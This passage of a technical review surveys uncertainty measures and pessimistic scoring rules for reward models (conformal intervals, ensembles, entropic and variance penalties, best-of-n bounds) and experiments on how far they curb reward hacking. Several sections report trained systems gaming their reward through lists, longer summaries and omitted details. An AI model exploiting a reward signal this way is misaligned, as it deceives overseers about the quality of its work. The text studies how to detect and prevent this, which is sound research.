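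Zhang, Ton and colleagues prove that taking the worst case of the average score across responses is less pessimistic than penalising each response separately. Suppose the weight on one feature is uncertain, half the responses have one unit of that feature, and the other half have minus one. Separate penalties lower every score. But any change in the weight raises half the scores and lowers the other half by the same amount, so the worst-case average equals the ordinary average.

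They compared the final systems on 200 conversation prompts and 100 Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders, and three people voted when its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie. The table gives wins and losses for the first system named in each row, and the rest were ties:

| Comparison | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPO against ordinary training | 31% to 20% | 75% to 18% |
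| AdvPO against ordinary training with references | 35.5% to 25% | 55% to 39% |
| AdvPO against AdvPO without references | 36.5% to 30.5% | 74% to 17% |
| Last-layer penalty against ordinary training | 33.5% to 27% | 50% to 30% |
| Last-layer penalty against ensemble penalty | 39.5% to 31% | 64% to 26% |

Much of AdvPO's advantage on the summaries seems to come from the reference responses. When ordinary training used them too, AdvPO's lead fell from 57 points to 16. With so few prompts, neither of its leads over ordinary training with references would be significant at the 5% level on its own. The last row is more relevant to the choice of measure, because both systems lowered each response's score by its own uncertainty. The last-layer version won on both tasks, but the ensemble's members were smaller than the single model, so the result may reflect their weaker predictions as well as their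 spread.

### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction starts from errors on held-out data and works with any predictor. For a 90% interval, the simplest version has four steps:

1. Set aside outputs that have human answers and that the predictor has not seen, for example 99 of them.
2. Measure the distance between each predicted answer and the real one.
3. Sort the distances and take the 90th smallest, which is 90% of 99 + 1.
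4. Add and subtract that distance from each new prediction.

If the 90th smallest distance is 1.2 points, a prediction of 3.1 gives an interval from 1.9 to 4.3. The guarantee requires the new output to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that every order of the 100 outputs is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds for any predictor and any distribution of errors. It fails if training has moved the system to a different kind of output.

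*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) builds such intervals around a language model's ratings and uses their width to measure uncertainty, without retraining the judge or using a special prompt. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) does the same for several language-model judges that rate on scales such as 1 to 5, and can widen an interval to include the neighbouring ratings. This makes the interval more likely to contain the true rating, but widening 1.9–4.3 outwards to whole ratings gives 1–5, which covers the whole scale.

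The 90% guarantee is an average over outputs, so the intervals could cover 99% of answers to easy questions and 60% of answers to hard ones. The simplest version gives every output the same margin, so lowering scores by that margin does not change their order. A useful measure needs intervals that are wider for less predictable outputs.

The width also mixes predictor uncertainty with reviewer disagreement, because the interval has to cover individual answers. Reviewers all rate response B either 1 or 5, so even a perfect predictor of the mean, which gives 3, needs an interval from 1 to 5 to cover their answers. Calibrating on the average of a large panel would remove most of the disagreement from the width, but would require many more ratings per output.

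### Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines conformal prediction with quantiles to get intervals that vary in width. The model learns from ratings and divides the predicted distribution for each response into bands of equal probability, with the median as the score. With 20 bands, any 18 should contain 90% of ratings, but the model may be overconfident. The method therefore uses held-out responses to find how many neighbouring bands are needed for the narrowest run of that many to contain the real rating. If 19 bands are needed to cover 90% of the held-out ratings, the interval for each new response is its narrowest run of 19. Intervals are narrower for responses whose predicted distribution is more concentrated.

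The width then changes how much each response influences training. The method modifies group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to one prompt and compares their rewards. A response's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is normally

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

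Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with four responses to a request for a brief tip. A long, repetitive response mistakenly gets a reward of 20, and a helpful one gets 8. The group mean is 9, so the long response gets an advantage of +1.66 and the helpful one gets −0.15, which means training would encourage the long response.

The new method treats the interval width as noise in the reward. For a 90% interval, the noise variance of response i is

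Nᵢ = (width / 1.645)²

Subtracting the average noise variance from the variance of the group's rewards leaves the signal variance S, an estimate of how much the responses really differ. The new advantage is

A = S / (S + Nᵢ) × (reward − group mean) / √S

The first factor is near 1 for a narrow interval and near zero for a very wide one. The formula for Nᵢ is harsher than it needs to be because it treats the whole width of a 90% interval as 1.645 standard deviations. In a normal distribution, half the width is 1.645 standard deviations, so Nᵢ is four times the variance that the interval implies.

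Suppose the long response has a noise variance of 100 and the other three have 1 each. The group variance is about 43.9 and the average noise is 25.75, so S is about 18.2. The long response's advantage falls from +1.66 to +0.40, but the helpful response's advantage goes from −0.15 to −0.22. It stays negative because the group mean still includes the mistaken reward of 20 at full weight. Weighting the mean by reliability as well would address this.

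The experiments test the measure but not the training method. For each of three rating datasets, Pan and colleagues ranked test responses by uncertainty, kept the most certain half, and calculated R² (explained variation) for that half:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half, no uncertainty measure | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
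| Best other method | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

The measure identifies reliable predictions well on familiar data, but each method also makes its own predictions, so part of any gain may come from better predictions rather than better ranking. The paper's abstract reports less reward hacking, but the results include no reinforcement learning. The limitations section leaves a fuller test of policy training to future work and says calibration may fail if the system's outputs change a lot during training.

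### Comparing methods in RewardUQ

Most papers test one measure on one base model, so it is hard to tell whether the measure or the model explains the result. *RewardUQ* compared the 20 heads, the eight adapters, dropout and the Bayesian last layer under the same conditions. It trained each method on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tested it on RewardBench. The base models were general Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and versions of them that another group had already trained as reward models on 26 million comparisons.

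Each method gives a response an interval of plausible rewards. A prediction counts as confident if the two responses' intervals do not overlap. In its simplest form, the main metric is the share of correct predictions that are confident minus the share of wrong predictions that are confident. If 40 of 100 correct predictions and 2 of 10 wrong ones are confident, the result is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The version used in the experiments also gives some weight to overall accuracy.

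Two other metrics measure calibration. One compares predicted preference probabilities with how often people preferred the response. The other checks whether those frequencies fall outside the upper and lower bounds that the intervals imply. Very wide intervals would pass the second check, but they would score badly on the main metric because few predictions would be confident.

The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings, but the 20 heads beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback. The size and prior training of the base model mattered more than the choice of method. The Bayesian layer and the heads, which both leave the base model frozen, did much better when that model was already a reward model. With general language models, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which also adjust the base model. Gains diminished as models got larger, which the researchers attribute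 to overconfidence.

Calibration was similar across methods. The error in predicted probabilities was usually below 0.10 and the error in the bounds below 0.04, although the error in the bounds was much larger for the 20 heads on the largest general model. The researchers set the interval widths by hand, multiplying the uncertainty by 2 for the heads and dropout and by 0.5 for the Bayesian layer. A developer who uses these measures would need to tune that multiplier.

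The researchers left out policy training because its many settings would make the uncertainty estimates hard to judge. Their comparison can help a developer choose a base model, but it doesn't show which measure would rise as a policy learned to exploit the reward model.

### Evidence on familiar and unfamiliar outputs

Reward models that are about equally accurate on familiar data can still disagree widely on other data. Accuracy on held-out data varied little among the 25 reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained for each task and size, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. Yet for both summaries and conversations, two models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses from the same 16 more than half the time. The models' rankings of new outputs became less correlated as reinforcement learning made those outputs less familiar, especially when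 the KL penalty was weak.

Eisenstein and colleagues warn that ensemble spread can underestimate uncertainty far from the training data, where all the members may extend the same pattern in the wrong direction. Young's simulated ensembles, described earlier, are an extreme case.

| Measure | On familiar data | On unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of separately trained models | Not tested for calibration in these studies | Disagreement grew during reinforcement learning (Eisenstein and colleagues), but a small ensemble missed a growing error (Zhang, Ton and colleagues) |
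| Heads, adapters, dropout and Bayesian last layer | Mostly well calibrated on RewardBench (*RewardUQ*) | Not tested under optimisation |
| AdvPO's last-layer measure | Scale tuned by hand | Rose with the proxy's error on two tasks |
| Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling | Identified the more accurate predictions on three datasets | Not tested under optimisation |

A developer can check calibration with held-out answers from the original reviewers. Checking whether uncertainty rises with the predictor's errors requires new human answers on outputs from the system in training, collected at several stages. If the errors grow between stages but the estimated uncertainty doesn't, the developer can't rely on that estimate to detect reward hacking. The developer can also use the new answers to recalibrate a conformal interval, but the new guarantee holds only until the system's outputs change again.

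## Pessimistic scoring rules and the argument for them

Part of the argument for lowering a score when the predictor is unsure is statistical, and it applies even to a predictor with no systematic errors.

### Selection error

Suppose 100 outputs are equally good, and each one's score is its true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each score is unbiased, but the highest is about 2.5 too high on average, because it is the one with the highest noise. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives average overestimates of about 0.85 for three options and about 2 for 30. The average overestimate for n options grows slowly and never exceeds √(2 log n), which is 3.0 for n = 100 and 4.3 for n = 10,000.

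Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer’s curse*, showed that a chosen option tends to fall short of its estimate even when every estimate is unbiased. Their remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning a belief about how good the options were likely to be before anyone scored them. If true quality and noise are both normally distributed, the adjusted score is

prior mean + V / (V + E) × (score − prior mean)

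where V is the variance of true quality across outputs and E is the variance of the noise in this output's score. If all the scores are equally noisy, the adjustment lowers the winning score but leaves the ranking alone. Subtracting an equal penalty from every score does the same. Uncertainty can change the choice only if the predictor is surer about some outputs than others.

Suppose true quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An output that scores 2 with a noise variance of 0.25 has an adjusted score of 1.6, and an output that scores 3 with a noise variance of 2 has an adjusted score of 1.0, so the output with the lower raw score has the higher expected quality. The same adjustment raises a score of −3 with a noise variance of 2 to −1.0, whereas a pessimistic rule would lower it. This difference hardly matters in best-of-n, which would reject the output either way. It matters more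 in reinforcement learning, because very low scores also change the model.

A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use. The problem is worse for outputs unlike any that reviewers have rated, since nobody knows how good such outputs usually are. Pessimistic rules don't need a prior, but the developer has to choose the size of the penalty.

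### The main rules

Pessimistic rules usually start from an ensemble whose members give an output the scores r1 to rK. Suppose eight of ten members score an output 1 and two score it −1. The mean m is 0.6. Eight scores lie 0.4 above the mean and two lie 1.6 below it, so the variance v is (8 × 0.16 + 2 × 2.56)/10 = 0.64, and the standard deviation is 0.8.

| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
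| Mean | m | 0.6 |
| Minimum | lowest of r1 to rK | −1 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | m − λv | 0.28 |
| Standard deviation penalty, λ = 1 | m − λ√v | −0.2 |
| Lower quantile, 10% | score with 10% of members below it | −1 |
| Entropic rule, β = 1 | −β log E[exp(−r/β)] | 0.18 |

Here λ sets the size of the penalty, E is the average over members, and a smaller β makes the entropic rule more pessimistic.

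*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty for ensembles of reward models. They point out that the mean is not a pessimistic rule. If one member of ten overrates a response by 10 points, the mean rises by one point, and a trained system can exploit that member's mistake. The minimum prevents this as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response. It also has no setting to tune, but it can be too cautious.

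The minimum of the members' scores becomes more pessimistic as the ensemble grows, for the same reason that the top-scoring candidate tends to be overrated. If members' errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest score is on average 0.85 below the truth for three members, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. A developer who adds members to get a better estimate therefore also increases the penalty.

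Doubling every score doubles the mean and the standard deviation but quadruples the variance, so the developer has to halve λ in the variance rule to keep the same ranking. The variance rule also penalizes small disagreements less, and large ones more, than the standard deviation rule does.

A lower quantile can change abruptly with the level chosen. In the example, the 10% quantile is −1 but the 25% quantile is 1, which is higher than the mean. A quantile also doesn't depend on how bad the scores below it are, so replacing both scores of −1 with −100 would leave the 25% quantile at 1. An alternative is to average the worst scores, a measure called conditional value at risk. For the worst half of the ensemble, this gives (−1 − 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.2.

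### Deriving the entropic rule

In June 2026, Hahami and colleagues showed how several of these rules are related. They imagine an adversary who can replace the ensemble's distribution of scores, p, with a worse one, Q. The adversary wants a low average score but pays for moving away from p. The pessimistic score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

minimum over Q of (average score under Q + β × KL(Q, p))

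KL is the same measure of distance as in the KL penalty, but here it compares two distributions of scores for one response instead of two distributions of responses. The solution Q multiplies the probability of each score r by exp(−r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Substituting this Q into the formula gives the entropic rule, −β log E[exp(−r/β)].

In the ten-member example with β = 1, the adversary raises the weight on the two low scores from 20% to 65%. This lowers the average score from 0.6 to −0.30. Adding the 0.47 penalty for changing the weights gives a total of about 0.18.

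When β is large, moving is expensive and the adversary stays close to p. In the formula, exp(−r/β) is then close to 1 − r/β, its average is close to 1 − m/β, and the result is close to the mean. When β is small, the lowest scores dominate the average. If k of the K members share the lowest score, the result is close to

minimum + β log(K/k)

which tends to the minimum as β shrinks to zero.

For normally distributed scores with mean μ and variance σ², the average of exp(−r/β) is exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −β leaves

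μ − σ²/(2β)

This is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). The variance rule is therefore exact for normal scores and an approximation for other distributions. In the ten-member example, the approximation is good only when β is large:

| β | Variance rule, m − v/(2β) | Entropic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | −2.6 | −0.84 |

At β = 0.1, the variance rule gives a score far below −1, the lowest score from any member. No weighted average of the ten members' scores could be that low. The variance rule can go so low because it treats the scores as normally distributed, and a normal distribution has no lowest value. For this ensemble, the rule's score is below every member's whenever β is less than 0.2.

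The variance rule is also unaffected by the direction of the disagreement. Suppose eight members give 0.2 and two give 2.2. The mean is still 0.6 and the variance 0.64, so at β = 1 the variance rule again gives 0.28. The entropic rule gives 0.39, compared with 0.18 before, because no member now gives a very low score. Subtracting one standard deviation gives −0.2, which is again below every member's score.

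Despite this, Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles. A small ensemble may miss the rare low scores that most affect the entropic rule, so that rule's result tends to be too high, and a single very low score can change it greatly when β is small. Their version of the variance rule estimates the variance by dividing by K − 1 instead of K, which would lower the result at β = 1 from 0.28 to 0.24. A developer who uses the variance rule could at least keep the result from falling below the lowest member's score.

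They also suggest setting β equal to the weight on the KL penalty in training, so that λ needs no tuning. But they acknowledge that the two settings serve different purposes and need not be equal. Their suggestion can also make the penalty very large. Coste and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.01 in some of their reinforcement learning runs, which would make λ = 50, compared with the 0.5 that worked best in their best-of-n experiments. Fixing λ by theory also requires the ensemble's spread to be accurate, while tuning can partly make up for a spread that is too large or too small.

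### A derivation that rewards uncertainty

The same paper derives a second rule that raises the score when the predictor is unsure. It treats "this response is ideal" as an event with probability exp(r/β), after shifting the scores so that the highest possible one is zero. Averaging that probability over the uncertain score, then converting it back into a score, gives

β log E[exp(r/β)]

For normal scores this equals μ + σ²/(2β), so the uncertainty penalty becomes a bonus of the same size. The ten-member example gets 0.81 at β = 1, above its mean of 0.6.

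The bonus arises because the exponential curve bends upwards, so a chance of a very good response adds more than an equal chance of a bad one takes away. Suppose β = 1, and one response is certain to score 0 while another is equally likely to score 1 or −1. The certain response gets exp(0) = 1. The uncertain one gets (2.72 + 0.37)/2 = 1.54, which corresponds to a score of 0.43.

A pessimistic scoring rule therefore needs a reason beyond uncertainty. If the predicted distribution were correct for every output, including unusual ones, choosing the highest mean would give the best true quality on average, and any penalty that changed the choice would lower that average. Smith and Winkler's adjustment likewise takes the prior into account and then uses the mean, without a further penalty. A penalty makes sense if very bad outputs matter more than very good ones, or if the distribution is likely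 to be wrong in the system's favour. The imagined adversary represents the second case, because a system that searches for high scores will tend to find outputs whose quality the predictor overestimates.

### Carrying uncertainty through the scoring function

In a two-step design, the developer has to decide where to subtract the penalty. Suppose the scoring function uses the predicted shares of reviewers who would call a response helpful and harmful:

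s = 2 × helpful − 3 × harmful

The predictor forecasts a share of 0.8 for helpful, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a share of 0.2 for harmful, with a standard deviation of 0.15. These standard deviations describe uncertainty about the shares, not disagreement among reviewers. The ordinary score is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0.

Lowering both predictions by one standard deviation gives 0.7 and 0.05, and the score rises to 1.4 − 0.15 = 1.25. The adjustment is meant to be cautious, but it increases the score because a lower prediction for harmful raises it. A system trained on this score could gain by producing responses whose harmfulness is hard to predict.

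Moving each prediction in the direction that lowers the score avoids this mistake. With 0.7 for helpful and 0.35 for harmful, the score is 0.35. But this assumes that every prediction is wrong in the worst direction at once, which becomes less plausible as the number of questions grows. If nine questions each contribute an independent error with the same standard deviation, the standard deviation of the total error is only three times as large, but moving all nine answers by one standard deviation each lowers the score by nine standard deviations.

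A better method is to work out the uncertainty of the final score and subtract it there. For a weighted sum, the variance depends on the correlation ρ between the two errors:

variance of s = (2 × 0.1)² + (3 × 0.15)² − 2 × 2 × 3 × ρ × 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.2425 − 0.18ρ

| Correlation between the errors | Standard deviation of s | Score minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
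| 0 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| −0.5 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| −1 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

With a positive correlation, a predictor that overestimates one share also overestimates the other, perhaps because it predicts "yes" too often, and the errors partly cancel in the score. A negative correlation is more dangerous because both errors can raise the score, as when a polished style makes the predictor overestimate helpfulness and underestimate harm. Treating the errors as independent gives 0.51 in every row, which overrates the kind of response that reward hacking would favour.

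Applying f to each ensemble member's predictions accounts for the correlation automatically. It also works for curved functions and thresholds, where a calculation based on the slope of f can fail. Suppose f blocks any response with a harmful share above 0.3. This rule has zero slope at a prediction of 0.2, so the slope-based calculation gives it no uncertainty. Yet if the error is normally distributed, there is a 25% chance that the true share is above 0.3. With enough members, some will predict a share above 0.3, and the spread of the final scores will include the risk.

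The penalty may also count some errors twice if the developer fitted f to predicted answers, because the fitted weights already discount unreliable predictions. In that case, the penalty is most useful on unfamiliar outputs, where that discount is too small.

### The premises of the argument

The argument that pessimism reduces reward hacking has four premises:

1. A search for high scores finds outputs that the predictor overrates.
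2. The uncertainty measure is high on those outputs.
3. The penalty is large enough to cancel the overestimate.
4. Good outputs still score highly enough to win.

If all four hold, the search can gain little from the predictor's mistakes. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) prove a version of this argument for best-of-n in *From Curiosity to Caution*. Their rule is score − λ × uncertainty. In their simplified setting, a response is a list of normally distributed features, and its true reward is a weighted sum of the familiar ones. The reward model weights the familiar features correctly but also gives weight to unfamiliar features that don't affect quality.

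They prove that ordinary best-of-n then loses a fixed fraction of the reward it could have achieved. If the errors vary as much as the true reward does, the loss is 29%. The best available reward grows with n, so the loss in points grows too. The loss from the pessimistic rule stays below a limit that doesn't depend on n, provided the uncertainty measure is accurate enough and λ is large enough.

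However, best-of-n's true reward never falls in this setting, though it rises more slowly than it could. The theorem therefore shows that pessimism can recover some of the missed improvement, but it doesn't model the decline that Gao and colleagues observed under heavy optimisation.

#### Finding the predictor's errors

Reward hacking experiments strongly support the claim that search finds overrated outputs. But pessimism cannot help when the predicted answers are right and the questions are incomplete, as in the medical checklist experiment. It also cannot correct errors on questions that reviewers get wrong, such as whether a persuasive but false explanation is accurate.

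#### Uncertainty where the errors are

The theorem requires a measure of how far a response extends into unfamiliar features. Yu and colleagues propose one called caution. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and use the size of its error as the uncertainty. The error should be larger on unusual responses. They prove that this works for simplified linear and two-layer networks.

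The main objection is that being unfamiliar is different from being overrated. If every ensemble member shares a bias, such as a preference for long answers, the ensemble can overrate ordinary responses even when its spread and a measure of unfamiliarity are both low. Members can also agree on unfamiliar outputs, as in Young's simulations.

#### A large enough penalty

An uncertainty measure that rises with the error may still be on the wrong scale. If a response's score is 2 points too high and its measured uncertainty is 0.5, the penalty cancels the error only when λ is at least 4. In the theorem, λ must be at least the size of the reward model's mistaken weights divided by the fraction of the unfamiliarity that the measure is sure to detect. This condition is little help in choosing λ, because a developer who knew the mistaken weights could correct them directly.

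A poor measure of unfamiliarity quickly weakens the guarantee. In a case with one unfamiliar feature, where the true reward and the error both have a standard deviation of 1, a perfect measure allows λ to be 1, and the pessimistic rule loses at most 0.80 points. Best-of-n loses 0.73 points at n = 100 and passes 0.80 at about n = 200. If the measure may miss half of the unfamiliarity, λ has to be 2 and the limit doubles to 1.6 points. Best-of-n doesn't lose that much until n is above ten million. The pessimistic rule might lose less than this limit in practice, but the theorem no longer guarantees an advantage at any realistic n.

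Under heavy optimisation, a penalty should also steer the search towards responses that are overrated but have low predicted uncertainty. Suppose two responses are both worth 1 point. One scores 4 with an uncertainty of 3, and the other scores 2 with an uncertainty of 0.2. With λ = 1, their pessimistic scores are 1.0 and 1.8. The penalty cancels the first response's error but removes only 0.2 of the second's 1-point error, so the search selects the second.

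#### Good outputs that survive

In Yu and colleagues' setting, unfamiliar features never improve a response, so good outputs are almost guaranteed to survive. Real responses can be unusual and better, for example when they contain an original solution or a correction that most reviewers haven't seen.

Suppose an ordinary response scores 2 with an uncertainty of 0.2, and an unusual one scores 3 with an uncertainty of 1. The unusual response wins when λ is below 1.25 and loses when λ is above 1.25. A large λ means rejecting a better response if the unusual one's true quality is 3, while a small λ means accepting a worse response if its true quality is 1. The score and uncertainty are the same in both cases, so no choice of λ is right for both. The best value depends on how often unusual responses with high scores are good, and estimating that requires new human ratings.

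If the measure mixes reviewer disagreement with predictor uncertainty, the penalty may also reject responses that divide reviewers, even when the predictor can forecast exactly how reviewers would answer.

### Limiting how far rare outputs can rise

Pessimism can also work without a measure of each output's uncertainty. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) limit how much selection can raise the probability of any response, reasoning that a reward model is least reliable on responses the language model rarely produces.

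Rare responses can be a problem even when the reward model's mean squared error is small. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and a language model produces one particular response once in 10,000 tries. The reward model gives that response 1 when it deserves 0, and gives every other response its correct score, which is below 1. Its mean squared error is only 0.0001. Best-of-100 draws the bad response about 1% of the time and best-of-10,000 draws it 63% of the time, and both choose it whenever they draw it. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the loss from such errors grows roughly as √(n × mean squared error), where n is the number of responses drawn.

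Their alternative gives each sampled response the weight

w = max(0, (score − t)/β)

and chooses t so that the weights average 1. It then draws a response with probability proportional to its weight, instead of always taking the top score. Suppose four common responses are equally likely and score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With β = 0.2, t is one third, and the method chooses them with probabilities of 0%, 8%, 33% and 58%. The rare response with a false score of 1 gets a weight of about 3.3. Its chance of selection is therefore about 0.03%, and sampling more responses doesn't raise it.

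The cost is that a rare excellent response gets the same small weight. Huang and colleagues describe this limit with a coverage number C, which is larger when the language model seldom produces the good responses. If the target is a single response that the model gives a quarter of the time, C = 4. If the model gives it once in 10,000 tries, C = 10,000. They prove that no method using only the scores and the language model's own samples and probabilities can guarantee a worst-case loss below

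¼ × √(C × mean squared error)

With a mean squared error of 0.0001, this lower limit is 0.005 for C = 4 and 0.25 for C = 10,000. The scores alone cannot show whether a rare response is excellent or overrated, so any method risks choosing bad ones or missing good ones.

With the right β, their method comes within a constant factor of this limit for every sufficiently large n. That value depends on C and on the mean squared error, and developers usually know neither. The true reward can still fall as n grows if it starts above the guaranteed level. Yu and colleagues object that the method is too conservative because it treats all rare responses alike, including those that the reward model scores correctly. A penalty on individual responses can be more selective, but only if its uncertainty measure tracks the reward model's errors.

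Another option is to choose n cautiously. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) estimates how much each candidate n improves on taking a single response. It then chooses the n with the highest lower confidence bound on that improvement, or n = 1 if the data don't support any gain. This can stop a harmful search with high probability, but it doesn't change which response is selected for a given n.

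### Guarantees for lower confidence bounds

In December 2025, Liu and colleagues proved a guarantee for a form of best-of-n that chooses the response with the highest lower confidence bound:

lower bound = score − q × standard error

The standard error comes from the last layer of the reward model and accounts for differences in how reliably reviewers choose the better response. The multiplier q sets the confidence level.

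The idea behind the proof is short. If every interval contains the true reward, then

true reward of the chosen response
≥ lower bound of the chosen response
≥ lower bound of the best response
≥ true reward of the best response − 2q × its standard error

The second step holds because the rule chooses the highest lower bound. The loss therefore depends on how precisely the model can score the best response, not the others. If the best response has a standard error of 0.1 and q = 2, the loss is at most 0.4, even if another response has a standard error of 5. Ordinary best-of-n has no such limit, because it might choose the response with the very uncertain score.

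Standard errors shrink as the training data grow, so Liu and colleagues' limit on the average loss falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of human comparisons. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the limit. The comparisons need to cover the best kinds of responses, but not every possible response equally well.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response.
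- A reviewer's reliability is a weighted sum of known facts about the reviewer, with part of the sum fixed in advance.
- The comparisons are independent and vary enough in every feature to determine its weight.
- The estimates of the reward and of reviewers' reliability don't depend too strongly on each other.
- The fitting procedure starts close enough to the right weights and runs for long enough.
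- N is large enough for the estimation errors to be approximately normal.

The assumption that the features are known is the most doubtful one for a language model. In the experiments, the features are 2,048 numbers from a pretrained model with its final layer removed. If two responses have nearly the same features but very different quality, no set of weights can score both correctly, and the standard error doesn't account for that mistake. More comparisons would narrow the interval but wouldn't correct the mistake.

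The intervals also have to hold for many responses at once. An ordinary 95% interval, with q = 1.96, is meant for a single response. Among 100 responses, an average of two or three would have lower bounds that are too high, and selection favours those responses. The theorem avoids this by requiring q to cover errors in all the weights together. With 2,048 features, 95% confidence would need a q of about 46, which could make the penalty much larger than the differences between responses.

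In their test with a gold reward model, the pessimistic rule chose responses with gold scores 0.7% to 2.2% higher than those chosen by ordinary best-of-n at all five values of n. But the gold score fell by about 17% under both rules as n rose from 40 to 128. The guarantee compares the chosen response with the best one in the sample, so it doesn't exclude such a fall under either rule.

The assumptions look easier to meet in a two-step design, where the features are a few predicted answers. With nine questions and a linear scoring function, q would need to be about 4 instead of 46. However, the interval covers only uncertainty about the weights in f and takes the predicted answers as given. If the predictor wrongly gives a dangerous response a harmful share of 0.05, the interval doesn't widen. A developer would have to add the uncertainty in the answers separately, and the proof doesn't cover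 that step.

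## How far ensembles and pessimism prevent reward hacking

Ensembles of reward models have reduced reward hacking in most experiments since 2023, but they have seldom stopped it. Pessimistic rules clearly beat the plain mean in the first experiments and barely differed from it in some later ones. How well these methods work depends largely on which mistakes the ensemble's members share.

### The first test, with a gold model

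In 2023, Coste and colleagues added ensembles to the gold-model design that Gao and colleagues had introduced. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, then trained five proxies on the labels. Each proxy had 44 million parameters in the main experiments. All five started from the same pretrained model and saw the same data, so they differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. In a second version, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

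A language model with 1.4 billion parameters then wrote up to 12,500 responses to each prompt, and the ensemble chose the one it scored highest. Under the minimum and the variance penalty, the gold score never fell over that range, whether the labels were clean or a quarter of them were reversed. Under the mean, it did not fall with clean labels but eventually declined with the reversed ones. With clean labels, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single proxies, and with reversed labels they were up to about 75% higher.

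Reward hacking was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Over 3,000 training steps without a KL penalty, the pessimistic rules reduced the decline in the gold score but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably hurting performance. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which also held back real improvement. In this experiment, pessimism therefore greatly reduced the KL penalty needed but did not eliminate it.

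### Human preferences and shared hacks

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion later in 2023. They built two kinds of five-member ensemble from their 25 reward models for each task and size. In the first kind, every member had a different pretraining seed, while in the second, the members shared a pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in conversations, and writing summaries that stay true to a source document. The training labels for the first two tasks came from people instead of a gold model.

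A larger reward model, trained on the same human preferences, judged the results. For Reddit summaries chosen from 64 candidates, it preferred the choice of a single 3-billion-parameter reward model to a summary from the starting model 85.3% of the time. The ensembles did better:

| Members differ in | Mean | Mean minus one standard deviation | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
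| Fine-tuning seed | 87.3% | 87.2% | 86.7% | 86.8% |

The choice of ensemble members mattered more than the choice of rule for combining their scores, and the two pessimistic rules generally did no better than the mean. On conversations, the mean of the more varied ensemble won 81.6% of the time, and the other three rules won between 79.2% and 79.8%. Pessimistic rules did slightly better only for Reddit summaries with smaller reward models, where the researchers suspect that random variation between members was a bigger problem.

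Some ensembles failed outright in reinforcement learning. The next table gives the larger model's average score for conversations after training the system on the smallest reward models, which have 220 million parameters each. A weaker KL penalty lets the system move further from its starting point.

| Reward used in training | KL weight 0.1 | KL weight 0.05 | KL weight 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
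| Fine-tuning seeds, mean | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Fine-tuning seeds, mean minus one standard deviation | 1.43 | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Pretraining seeds, mean | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Pretraining seeds, mean minus one standard deviation | 1.34 | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Every score dropped from the second column to the third. The varied ensemble's score dropped least, and subtracting the standard deviation made it drop more. With the 3-billion-parameter reward models, the ensembles' scores kept rising even at a weight of 0.01. But a separate language model not trained on the preference data detected more reward hacking in those runs than the original judge did, so a judge trained on the same preferences can miss some of it.

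The researchers then looked for patterns in the outputs that training had exaggerated. In the human data for conversations, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses used a list format. After reinforcement learning, about half did, whether the reward came from the ensemble or from any of three individual members. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the passages they copied from the posts. Summaries from models trained for factual accuracy became shorter and omitted numbers, leaving fewer details to get wrong.

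These runs used the varied ensemble's mean score. A pessimistic rule would have changed little when every member gave the habit a high score, because the minimum would also be high and the spread small.

### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

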